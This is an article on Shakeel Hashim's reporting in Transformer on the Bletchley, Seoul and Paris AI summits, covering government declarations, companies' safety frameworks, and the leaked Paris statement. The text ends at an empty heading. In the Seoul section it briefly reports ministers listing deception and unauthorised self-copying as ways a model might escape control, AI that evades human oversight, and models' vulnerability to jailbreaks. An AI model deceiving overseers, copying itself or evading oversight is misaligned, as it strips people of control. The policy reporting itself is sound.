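# Shakeel Hashim's coverage of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits in Transformer

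## Hashim, Transformer and the summit at Bletchley Park

Shakeel Hashim is a journalist in London who founded and edits Transformer, a publication about AI policy. He reported on the intergovernmental AI summits in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and judged the Paris summit against an earlier one at Bletchley Park in England. His main contributions were publishing the Paris summit's closing statement before any country had signed it and arguing, in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, that the meeting had wasted the work of the first two.

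The British government hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, and that the purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them.

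South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Drawing on Politico, Transformer reported beforehand that nine politicians would meet on the first day to make a declaration on safety, and that 29 countries, including China, would hold wider talks on the second. Sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, and four more joined later. The companies mainly pledged to publish safety frameworks, which are documents on how they will measure and limit severe risks from their models. These frameworks are meant to include risk thresholds, the levels of risk or capability beyond which a model is unacceptable without further safeguards.

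France held the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Government leaders, international organisations, companies, researchers and civil society groups took part. Hashim published a draft of the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement) in Transformer's *Leaked*. The draft's stated aims are to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides.

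### Hashim and his newsletter

Transformer began as a private email. Hashim opened it to everyone in mid-May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, and wrote in the launch post that he had already spent a year sending a weekly summary to hundreds of people who work on AI in government, academia and non-profits. It stayed mostly a one-man newsletter for about another year, then took on editors and reporters and became a small newsroom with Hashim as its head.

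Hashim gave his fullest account of what he wants from Transformer to Daniel Filan, in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*. Filan released the interview in January 2025 on AXRP, his podcast about AI safety research, but they recorded it before the November 2024 US election. Hashim complained that nobody can keep up with a week of AI news, and that existing newsletters either rely on their own outlet's stories or cover only one part of the field. So his digest covers most items in a sentence and the big ones in a little more, with links to the details. The Transformer issue of 24 May 2024 is a fair example. It opens with two corrections to the previous week's issue, covers the whole Seoul summit in a few short bullets, and then moves on to the dispute over whether OpenAI had copied Scarlett Johansson's voice.

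Alongside the digest, Hashim does his own reporting and commentary. He told Filan that people in AI policy often have good arguments that nobody has written down briefly and simply, and that he tries to do that. He also mentioned his reporting on the lobbying against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

He has never presented any of this as neutral. In the launch post he called Transformer "unashamedly opinionated", like The Economist, where he used to work, and said that AI needs regulation. He also listed his conflicts of interest there. He had been head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and had advised many AI safety organisations on communications. At the time of the AXRP interview he was grants director and journalist in residence at Tarbell, a nonprofit that trains and funds journalists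 who cover AI. Tarbell is now Transformer's parent organisation, and Transformer names as its main funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for a good deal of AI safety work. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), funders get no say over stories. The likelier influence is that Hashim comes from a circle of people who were worried about catastrophic risk (very large-scale harm from AI, for example through weapons development or loss of human control) before most governments were.

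Hashim's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all of the intellectual work a person can do, matter most to his summit coverage. He told Filan that many AI researchers think AGI is possible and close, while most journalists "just don't buy it". He found their scepticism justified, since technologists have often promised to change the world and have often been wrong. But he thought reporters should at least treat the claim as a hypothesis and ask what AGI in two years would mean for the economy, politics, the climate and catastrophic risks. Instead, he saw journalists dismiss talk of short timelines as marketing, or profile the people who believe in them as curiosities. He went somewhat further himself, adding that there are "lots of good reasons" to think the companies will succeed. Someone with that view will want to know whether the governments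 at any AI summit prepared for AGI, and Bletchley is where governments first put something like that possibility in writing.

### What the countries signed

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. New Zealand joined in October 2024. In the text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories say that frontier AI poses "particular safety risks" from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system does something its makers and users did not intend. They add that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do, and that they are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In the document's strongest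 sentence, they say the models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

Six days after the summit closed, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, explained to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee why it was held when it was (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment, and neither governments nor the developers could predict what such models would be able to do.

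The declaration's commitments are much weaker than its description of the risks. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies across our countries", collaborating "as appropriate" and allowing for national circumstances. Clifford told the MPs that the declaration was a communiqué and created no formal obligations.

As well as warning of catastrophe, the signatories called fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content "critically important". At one roundtable, British researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when a question's wording hinted that the person asking was working class. According to Clifford, one of the big questions the summit left open was how far such harms count as a safety matter.

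### Testing before release

On the second day, a smaller group of ten governments, the EU and nine AI companies met. China did not attend. Clifford denied that its absence reflected any quarrel. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies do not serve customers in each other's markets, and that the British had always meant to limit the talks on intrusive security testing to countries that already cooperate on security.

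It is hard to tell exactly what the companies agreed to there. Clifford told the MPs that they would work with governments, including national security bodies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. The UK government's summary as chair is nearly as firm. In it, the government welcomes the companies' commitments to work with Britain's new AI safety institute on testing before deployment. (An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks; Britain launched the first at Bletchley.) *Safety Testing* (2023), the session's own text, issued by the UK government, is vaguer. The participants "recognised the importance of" collaborating on tests, and the governments recognised an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, before and after deployment, for models "developed within their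 countries". No company promises in the text to show a given model to a given government by a given date. On a literal reading, the US government would take the lead on an American company's model, with the UK helping "as appropriate".

Clifford told the committee that although he believed the companies had entered the arrangement in good faith, they could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Britain wanted the same form of access the public would get, rather than the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It would have access through a chatbot if the company planned to release a chatbot, and to the full model if the company planned to release everything.

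Within six months there were reports that companies had not followed through. Fortune (2024) relayed a Politico story of late April 2024 that neither OpenAI nor Meta had given the British institute access for testing before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, repeated the report in its newsletter and added Anthropic, which left Google DeepMind as the only company that had given access. The institute's own statements are more positive but do not contradict this. Its chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), announced in February in *Third progress report* that pre-deployment testing had begun. In May the institute, UK AISI, wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and of having tested "a frontier model" before its release, which could be true if only one company had cooperated. Whether the others broke a promise depends on which British account one uses.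 If Politico was right, they fell short of what Clifford described to Parliament, though it is hard to find a specific commitment in the session's text that they broke.

Transformer's early public issues don't cover this, although it seems a natural subject for the newsletter. In mid-May Transformer noted that the institute had released Inspect, its software for running safety evaluations. On 24 May it reported the institute's finding that all the language models tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Neither issue mentions access. Politico's story had come out about two weeks before the newsletter went public, which may be the whole explanation. Hashim came closest in the 14 June issue, where he reported the Labour Party's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing and quoted a line from his own essay, "We're relying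 on companies to keep their commitments". He was writing about AI companies in general and did not mention the Bletchley tests.

### The expert report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. The terms are in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the review and supplied the secretariat. The participating countries would name representatives to an advisory panel. The writers were to summarise existing research on frontier AI without producing new material or making policy recommendations. Clifford said the review was modelled on the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science, though he was careful not to press the comparison. China, which was absent from the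 testing session, agreed to support the review.

Bengio's group presented an interim version of its report at Seoul and the full one at Paris. The UK government says neither industry nor governments influenced the content. This is the Bletchley outcome whose delivery is easiest to confirm. Hashim covered the 132-page interim version in his first public issue. His impression from what he had read by then was that "there is so much we don't know and everything is uncertain", and he added, "Which seems true!"

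### Bletchley as a yardstick

Hashim seems to have published nothing about Bletchley when it happened. Transformer had no public edition until six months later, and in the launch post he said he was excited to be "writing about AI publicly again", which suggests he hadn't done so for a while. His private digest was probably already running in November 2023 and may well have covered the summit, but it went only to a closed list of readers. He first gave his view of Bletchley publicly in February 2025, when he compared it with the Paris summit.

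In the opinion piece, Hashim wrote that "Bletchley had established a serious focus on catastrophic risks." The leak article in Transformer supported this claim by quoting the declaration. It quotes the passage on misuse and control accurately, and that passage supports his point. But the phrase "poses significant risks", which he places just before it, comes from an earlier paragraph that includes everyday uses of AI, in areas such as housing and employment. He also quotes the countries as committing to "building … risk-based policies", and omitting the word "respective" makes a line about each country's own policies sound more like a joint programme. He left out the declaration's sentence about catastrophic harm, which would have supported his point better than either phrase.

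People who wrote about Bletchley at the time were less sure what it had established. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, largely admired the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that governments had failed to hold any such conversation about the internet a generation earlier, that inviting China was right, and that a framework with further meetings already planned was worth having even if the agreements were "relatively thin on detail". But he also described a polite and fundamental disagreement between participants who feared human extinction and others, most prominently Meta's delegation, who thought the dangers fairly mild. Martin put himself between them, among people who see a set of separate and manageable security problems. He worried that too much attention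 to the extreme case would repeat the mistake governments made when they prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came while ordinary data theft flourished. He wrote that world leaders would someday have to decide whether existential risk belonged at the centre of policy, but that "Bletchley was not yet that moment".

That limits Hashim's claim more than it refutes it. Clifford, who had helped run the summit, told MPs that it had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and according to the chair's summary, participants agreed that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were especially pressing. Bletchley did focus on catastrophic risk, but participants never agreed on how much weight to give it, so Paris could hardly have abandoned a consensus on that question.

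Rory Bathgate was harsher, in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. He saw national salesmanship in the Americans using the occasion to announce their own safety institute, days after President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and in the British using it to announce supercomputers. Bathgate quoted Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who expected the declaration to have no "real impact on how AI is regulated". He also took it as a bad sign that Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was still pleading for a network of safety institutes after the countries had signed. That turned out better than he expected, since several governments agreed at Seoul to set one up, though China was not among those Transformer named. His complaint about regulation is harder to answer. If Bletchley bound nobody, then critics can fairly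 accuse the Paris summit of dropping a subject and a programme of work, which is less serious than breaking an obligation.

Hashim could have made more, though, of the programme for later summits. According to the UK government, the participants agreed to defer several more ambitious ideas to the summits in Korea and France. These included turning the voluntary commitments into law, presuming some models dangerous until their developers had shown them to be safe, and letting governments test models during training. When an MP asked Clifford whether the later meetings would stay focused on safety, he said that this "will be for the hosts". He added that Britain had pitched the event to both hosts as "the AI safety summit" and both had accepted it as that, though France went on to call its own the AI Action Summit.

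## Seoul: the companies' pledges and what became of them

Companies and governments made separate promises at the Seoul summit. The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The same day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation in safety science, and on 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. The companies and the ministers both spoke of setting thresholds for severe risk before the French summit, so their promises are easy to confuse. Most of the companies did at least part of what they had promised, but the governments apparently did not.

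### Hashim's report

Hashim covered all this in Transformer two days after the summit, almost without comment. He reported that the companies had signed the commitments and named eight of the sixteen, but didn't say what the commitments were. He also reported that 27 nations and the EU had committed to working on "severe risks", including AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. He noted that China hadn't signed, though Britain stressed in its press release that China had taken part in the discussions. He called the leaders' declaration "pretty generic".

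Hashim called one passage of the ministers' statement "perhaps the most important section". In it the ministers ask for more data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can carry out long tasks on their own. They also acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such models, with safeguards such as meaningful human oversight. He didn't explain his choice, but it fits his view that AGI may be close. The ministers were more specific here than the countries had been at Bletchley. Just before this passage, they list deception and unauthorised self-copying among the ways a model might escape control.

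The passage is a weak promise, though, because the ministers only "note" and "acknowledge" things and set no date for action. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the press release that closed the summit, made it sound firmer with its claim that countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards".

Hashim also reported that the US, the UK, Japan, Singapore, the EU and others had said they would establish an international network of AI safety institutes. The leaders themselves expressed a "shared ambition to develop" one in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its members might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and build tests together. Hashim noted in the same issue that the American institute planned to host a meeting of its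 counterparts later that year, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

Hashim gave the summit less room than the Scarlett Johansson-OpenAI story, which he called the "talk of the town". In the same issue, he relayed a Fortune report that OpenAI had never given its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, the 20% of computing power it had promised. OpenAI had also signed the summit's new voluntary safety pledges, but Hashim didn't connect them to the promise it had reportedly broken.

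### What the companies promised

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the companies' pledges in full, titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies made eight numbered commitments with one firm deadline. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France.

In its framework, each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them. It would assess how close its models were to those thresholds before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would also describe the safeguards meant to keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one. The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk low enough.

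That last promise is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, taking advice from its home government only "as appropriate". A company may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, though it should still share them with "trusted actors" such as its government. The signatories may also change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. The text sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

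### What the governments promised

The ministers had the same target date as the companies, the French summit, but used weaker language. In their statement, included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before that summit.

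Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the press release that companies would set thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together to "set thresholds where risks become severe". If governments had agreed on those thresholds, outsiders could have compared them with each company's own limits. The governments' agreement would still have lacked China's signature, although one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the companies' text.

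### Who met the deadline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks. Besides the first three, they came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, all original signatories, and from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined later. xAI's was still a draft. The other two late signatories, the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax, had not published one. According to the UK government's page for the pledges, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added names to the list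 on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

So ten of the original sixteen companies had a framework at or soon after the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, published a harsher assessment on 19 February, finding that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment. Both figures can be right, because METR counted frameworks and the Midas Project judged their contents. In the Midas Project's view, Meta and xAI fell short even though they had published frameworks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, though it gave several of them credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models. The grades are a campaigner's judgement, and the tracker's creator advised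 people not to take them too seriously.

### The frameworks since then

The list did not grow for the rest of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) correctly noted in a November update that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve, but METR had already counted twelve in March. In December METR still counted twelve, out of twenty signatories.

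METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had no framework from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither among the twelve. All three Chinese signatories lacked a framework, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem is not specifically Chinese, since five of the eight companies that defaulted are from elsewhere.

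A published framework also need not contain the promise to stop. In its December edition METR recorded which frameworks had capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards), and which had conditions for halting deployment or development:

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
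| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

By this count, six of the twenty signatories had put all the main parts of the Seoul pledge in writing. They include most of the companies with the strongest models, so the result is better than it first looks. But METR recorded only whether each element was present, not how good the frameworks were. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came bottom with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, a point also made in the paper. Still, a company that adopted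 all of its peers’ best practices would have scored 54%.

The study's more damaging finding is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) raises the related problem that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their published frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had at least promised to commission outside reviews.

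The evidence for 2026 is patchier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies, seven of which had signed at Seoul. Five of those seven had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not, nearly a year and a half after the deadline. In its response to the index in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral did not address the missing framework. It argued instead that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need.

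The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which did publish frameworks, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. They traced Anthropic's retreat to version 3.0 of its framework, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers share its concerns, but anyone can check the changes in the companies' published documents.

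It is arguable whether those companies broke the Seoul pledge. They had said in 2024 that their approaches might evolve, so a company that rewrites its framework and publishes its reasons is doing something the pledge allowed. But the commitment not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for what rivals are doing. Google DeepMind had effectively added one by February 2025, when it wrote in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It is hard to see how a company that makes stopping conditional on what others do can claim to have kept the original promise.

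### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of an outright breach concerns the pledge of public transparency. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out in April that Google had made this pledge at Seoul, and that its spokesperson had not said whether the British or American institutes had evaluated the model.

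In July a member of the British Parliament asked the government whether Google had complied. Feryal Clark, the minister who answered, expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest framework, but did not say whether Google had complied. The website Parallel Parliament republishes her reply in *Google* (2025).

The following month, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The number of signatories had risen to 63 on PauseAI's page for the letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), where Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treat such commitments as optional. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with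 the British institute only after releasing it. A year earlier, Google DeepMind was reportedly the only leading company to give the institute access before release.

PauseAI's briefing, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, treats the breach as clear. The wording of the commitments supports that view reasonably well, but not conclusively. The companies promised transparency about how they were carrying out the commitments but set no date for it, so lateness alone may not be a breach. PauseAI has a stronger case under the eighth commitment, in which the companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. Google could have met that commitment by saying in April that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

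### How concrete the commitments were

The governments' work on thresholds is much less well documented. The 27 countries do not seem to have published any joint proposals before the Paris summit, and the Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Some American states have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, but California's, at least, still lets the developer define the thresholds.

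Hashim later described Seoul as having secured concrete commitments, which is mostly fair for the companies. They promised a specific document by a set date, so the Midas Project could grade them nine days after the deadline. Nine companies that had no framework before Seoul had one by the following March. Some might have written one anyway, but the rush of publications around the Paris summit suggests that the deadline mattered. The promise to stop is less concrete than it sounds, because it depends on thresholds that each company sets and can change.

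The description is wrong for the governments. Ministers announced a plan to collaborate and an ambition to have proposals ready, so it would be hard to show that any of the 27 countries broke its word. Hashim's newsletter from that week mentioned neither the companies' deadline nor the governments' thresholds, so it would not have helped a reader distinguish the companies' pledges from the governments' plans.

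## Paris: the leaked statement and Hashim's case that the summit failed

In the week before the Paris summit, several people gave Hashim a draft, dated 30 January 2025, of the statement that countries were due to sign. Transformer published the full text with an article that found a lot of buzzwords and "little concrete action", and predicted that the United States would probably not sign. The French government did not respond to a request for comment.

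### The draft

The draft has fewer than a thousand words, most of them about access to AI, inclusion and economic development. Its most concrete item is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which unnamed "founding members" had launched to support shared data, model development, audits and training. The drafters also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They reaffirmed two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

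The drafters address safety in one short paragraph near the end, where they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The word "risks" appears only once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (broadly, false and misleading content). The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, risk thresholds or government testing of models. It also omits the International AI Safety Report, although the drafters name science as one of their three main principles. The computer scientist Alistair Knott, in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, noticed the same omission in the final version.

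Transformer was right that the leaked draft of the Paris statement barely mentions AI risks. It was less careful about Seoul, where it reported that ministers had agreed to identify risk thresholds, when their plan was to collaborate on them.

### The experts' reactions

The four people Transformer quoted included Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the UK AI Safety Institute. He dismissed the draft as "platitudes" and found nothing concrete in it on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". A governance expert who asked not to be named wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for companies being able to build AGI within a few years. The expert said leaving that out would be "inexcusably derelict".

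Nick Moës, executive director of the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, was partly favourable. He called the public-interest platform "promising" and the energy observatory an "important step forward", in line with recommendations his organisation had received in a consultation before the summit. But he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to groups.

The following week, Hashim wrote in an opinion piece for Transformer that experts had been "scathing" about the leak. He repeated the harshest phrases from Miotti and the anonymous expert without attributing them, and left out Moës. He also quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, who called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

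Russell's remark is not in the leak article, and Hashim doesn't say where it comes from. He may have heard it himself. He wrote his Transformer newsletter of 7 February, *How to think about DeepSeek*, from Paris, and in it he quoted another speaker at the first conference of Russell's association for safe and ethical AI, which was held around the summit. The remark fits Russell's complaint before the summit that France had downgraded safety, but it is unclear whether he was responding to the leaked draft or to the summit more generally.

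The prediction that the United States would not sign was correct. Transformer reasoned that the Trump administration would dislike the statement's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. Bradley added that if the Americans refused, Britain "should strongly consider also declining to sign", and neither country signed. On the summit's first day, Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* also reported, from its own sources, that the United States was expected not to sign, and added that the Biden administration had helped draft the statement.

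### The draft and the final text

Hashim called the final statement "identical to the leaked draft". The French presidency issued the official version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 11 February. Compared paragraph by paragraph, the two differ as follows:

| Part of the statement | Leaked draft | Final text |
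|---|---|---|
| Title | No footnote | Footnote: civil uses of AI only |
| 1. Participants and aims | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" |
| 2. Diversity and inclusion | | No change |
| 3. Priorities and actions | Founding members of the platform unnamed | Footnote with the names of nine countries |
| 4. Governance | No footnote | Footnote on the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process |
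| 5. Trust and safety | | No change |
| 6. Future meetings | | No change |

The final version also has a list of 58 signatory countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the true number is 57. China is among them, though it had not joined the ministers' statement at Seoul.

Only the footnote on civil uses affects the meaning much, because it excludes military AI from the statement. It doesn't explain why the statement omits cyberattacks and biological weapons, since the drafters described the restriction as "in line with the approach of previous Summits" and the countries at Bletchley had discussed both. The founding members are nearly the same countries that Axios listed as backers of Current AI, a public-private partnership starting up in Paris with $400 million. The platform in the draft therefore evidently had funding, which neither the draft nor Transformer's article made clear.

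European Union records show how settled the text already was. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission discussed drafts with member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted a "final version" on 4 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. Italy attached a reservation saying it would decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, because there were "not enough details about it available to date". Italy's reservation is better evidence of vagueness than the comments of most of the people Hashim quoted, because Italy was voting for the statement.

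Even so, small changes continued. The copy that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated on 7 February already has the footnote on civil uses. It also has a sentence about "mapping" existing areas of AI governance. In place of that sentence, both the leaked draft and the final text say that the countries take note of discussions in other international forums, so someone apparently changed the wording and then changed it back.

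So "identical" isn't literally correct, but nothing Hashim or his experts objected to had changed by the time countries signed. The organisers don't seem to have rewritten the text to please Washington either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended the summit, cites a report in The Times that the US wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN (RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by a British defence think tank). The leaked draft already omitted existential risk, and the final text still mentions the environment and the UN.

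Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that everyone was talking about the leak by the first morning. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Hashim with getting the text early, but wrote that it had nothing on transparency or previous commitments. The text mentions both, though not in any depth.

### The argument of the opinion piece

Hashim published *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* within days of the closing session. Rearranged as premises and a conclusion, his argument is roughly this:

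1. France turned what should have been a safety summit into a showcase for its own AI industry.
2. The organisers sidelined the expert report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.
3. They ignored the promises made at Seoul.
4. The people building the most advanced AI expect AGI within a few years and admit that they don't yet know how to make it safe.
5. Countries left to themselves put their narrow interests ahead of collective security.
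6. Therefore the "age of polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments must end", and governments need meaningful international agreements.

Hashim bases his claims about France, the expert report and Seoul on things he reported, though he words them as judgements. He bases his claim about AGI on company leaders' forecasts. The claim about national self-interest is his own generalisation from Paris, supported by unnamed experts he spoke to there.

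### France's showcase

Hashim describes "endless promotions" of the French AI company Mistral and other startups, and talk of France being "back in the AI race". Others who wanted more on safety described the summit similarly. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions President Macron's announcement of €109 billion in private investment for AI in France. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the AI risk researchers Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet call the summit a "successful fundraiser".

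Whether France took over a *safety* summit is more debatable, because it had told its partners in advance that the scope would be broader. The Council's note lists five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Hashim can reply that France inherited a safety agenda from Seoul whether it wanted one or not. That seems fair, but his complaint is then about how France used its freedom as host.

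Hashim's case has less support when he hints at a motive. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, had been France's digital minister, and Hashim writes that the "revolving door between government and industry was on full display". In an earlier social media post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Hashim called O's past work with Macron "one possible explanation" for the poor summit. The article omits that qualification, and Hashim gives no evidence that O or Mistral influenced the programme.

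### "Science fiction"

According to the leak article, Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Hashim wrote in the opinion piece that her dismissal of existential risks "set the tone".

Bouverot used similar words in a magazine interview shortly before the summit, but she was talking about narrower things. The agenda did not include the possibility that an AI system could escape human control, and she said of it, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She then recalled the excitement about ChatGPT at the time of Bletchley, saying, "There was a bit of a science fiction moment." She did not say the same about the risk that AI could help someone build a weapon, which is also a catastrophic risk. If this is the interview Hashim had in mind, Transformer turned remarks about loss of control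 and the mood of 2023 into a claim about catastrophic risk as a whole.

He was right about the tone, however. Campos and Touzet describe banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh remembers a speaker in the opening address dismissing existential risk as science fiction. The organisers used the phrase more innocently in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, where they hoped to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". The News (2025) quoted Bouverot as saying of the approach, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks."

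### The expert report

Hashim wrote that the organisers "quite literally" pushed the International AI Safety Report into a back room, as a side event, while executives took centre stage. Ó hÉigeartaigh also says that the report was discussed in a back room, and that companies had to present their safety frameworks offsite, in hotels around Paris, at sessions hastily arranged by participating organisations. Neither man identifies the room, and Ó hÉigeartaigh may have taken the phrase from Hashim, but he was at the summit and his account agrees with Hashim's.

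The *International AI Safety Report* "was presented at the AI Action Summit", according to the UK government's page for the report. This seems to be a contradiction, but the two accounts are consistent if "the summit" includes the events around it. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, presented it at the ENS, a Paris university, on the Thursday before the leaders met, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. He presented it again on 11 February, while the leaders' summit was in its second day, at an event run by a think tank with Microsoft and a group called Impact AI and hosted by a law firm, according to Van de Blankevoort (2025), *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety*.

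Knott attended a workshop on AI safety institutes where speakers made the same complaint, calling the summit "a wasted opportunity" and saying that it should have featured the report more. Their comments and the report's absence from the statement are enough to support Hashim's claim, whether or not the account of the room is accurate.

### The promises from Seoul

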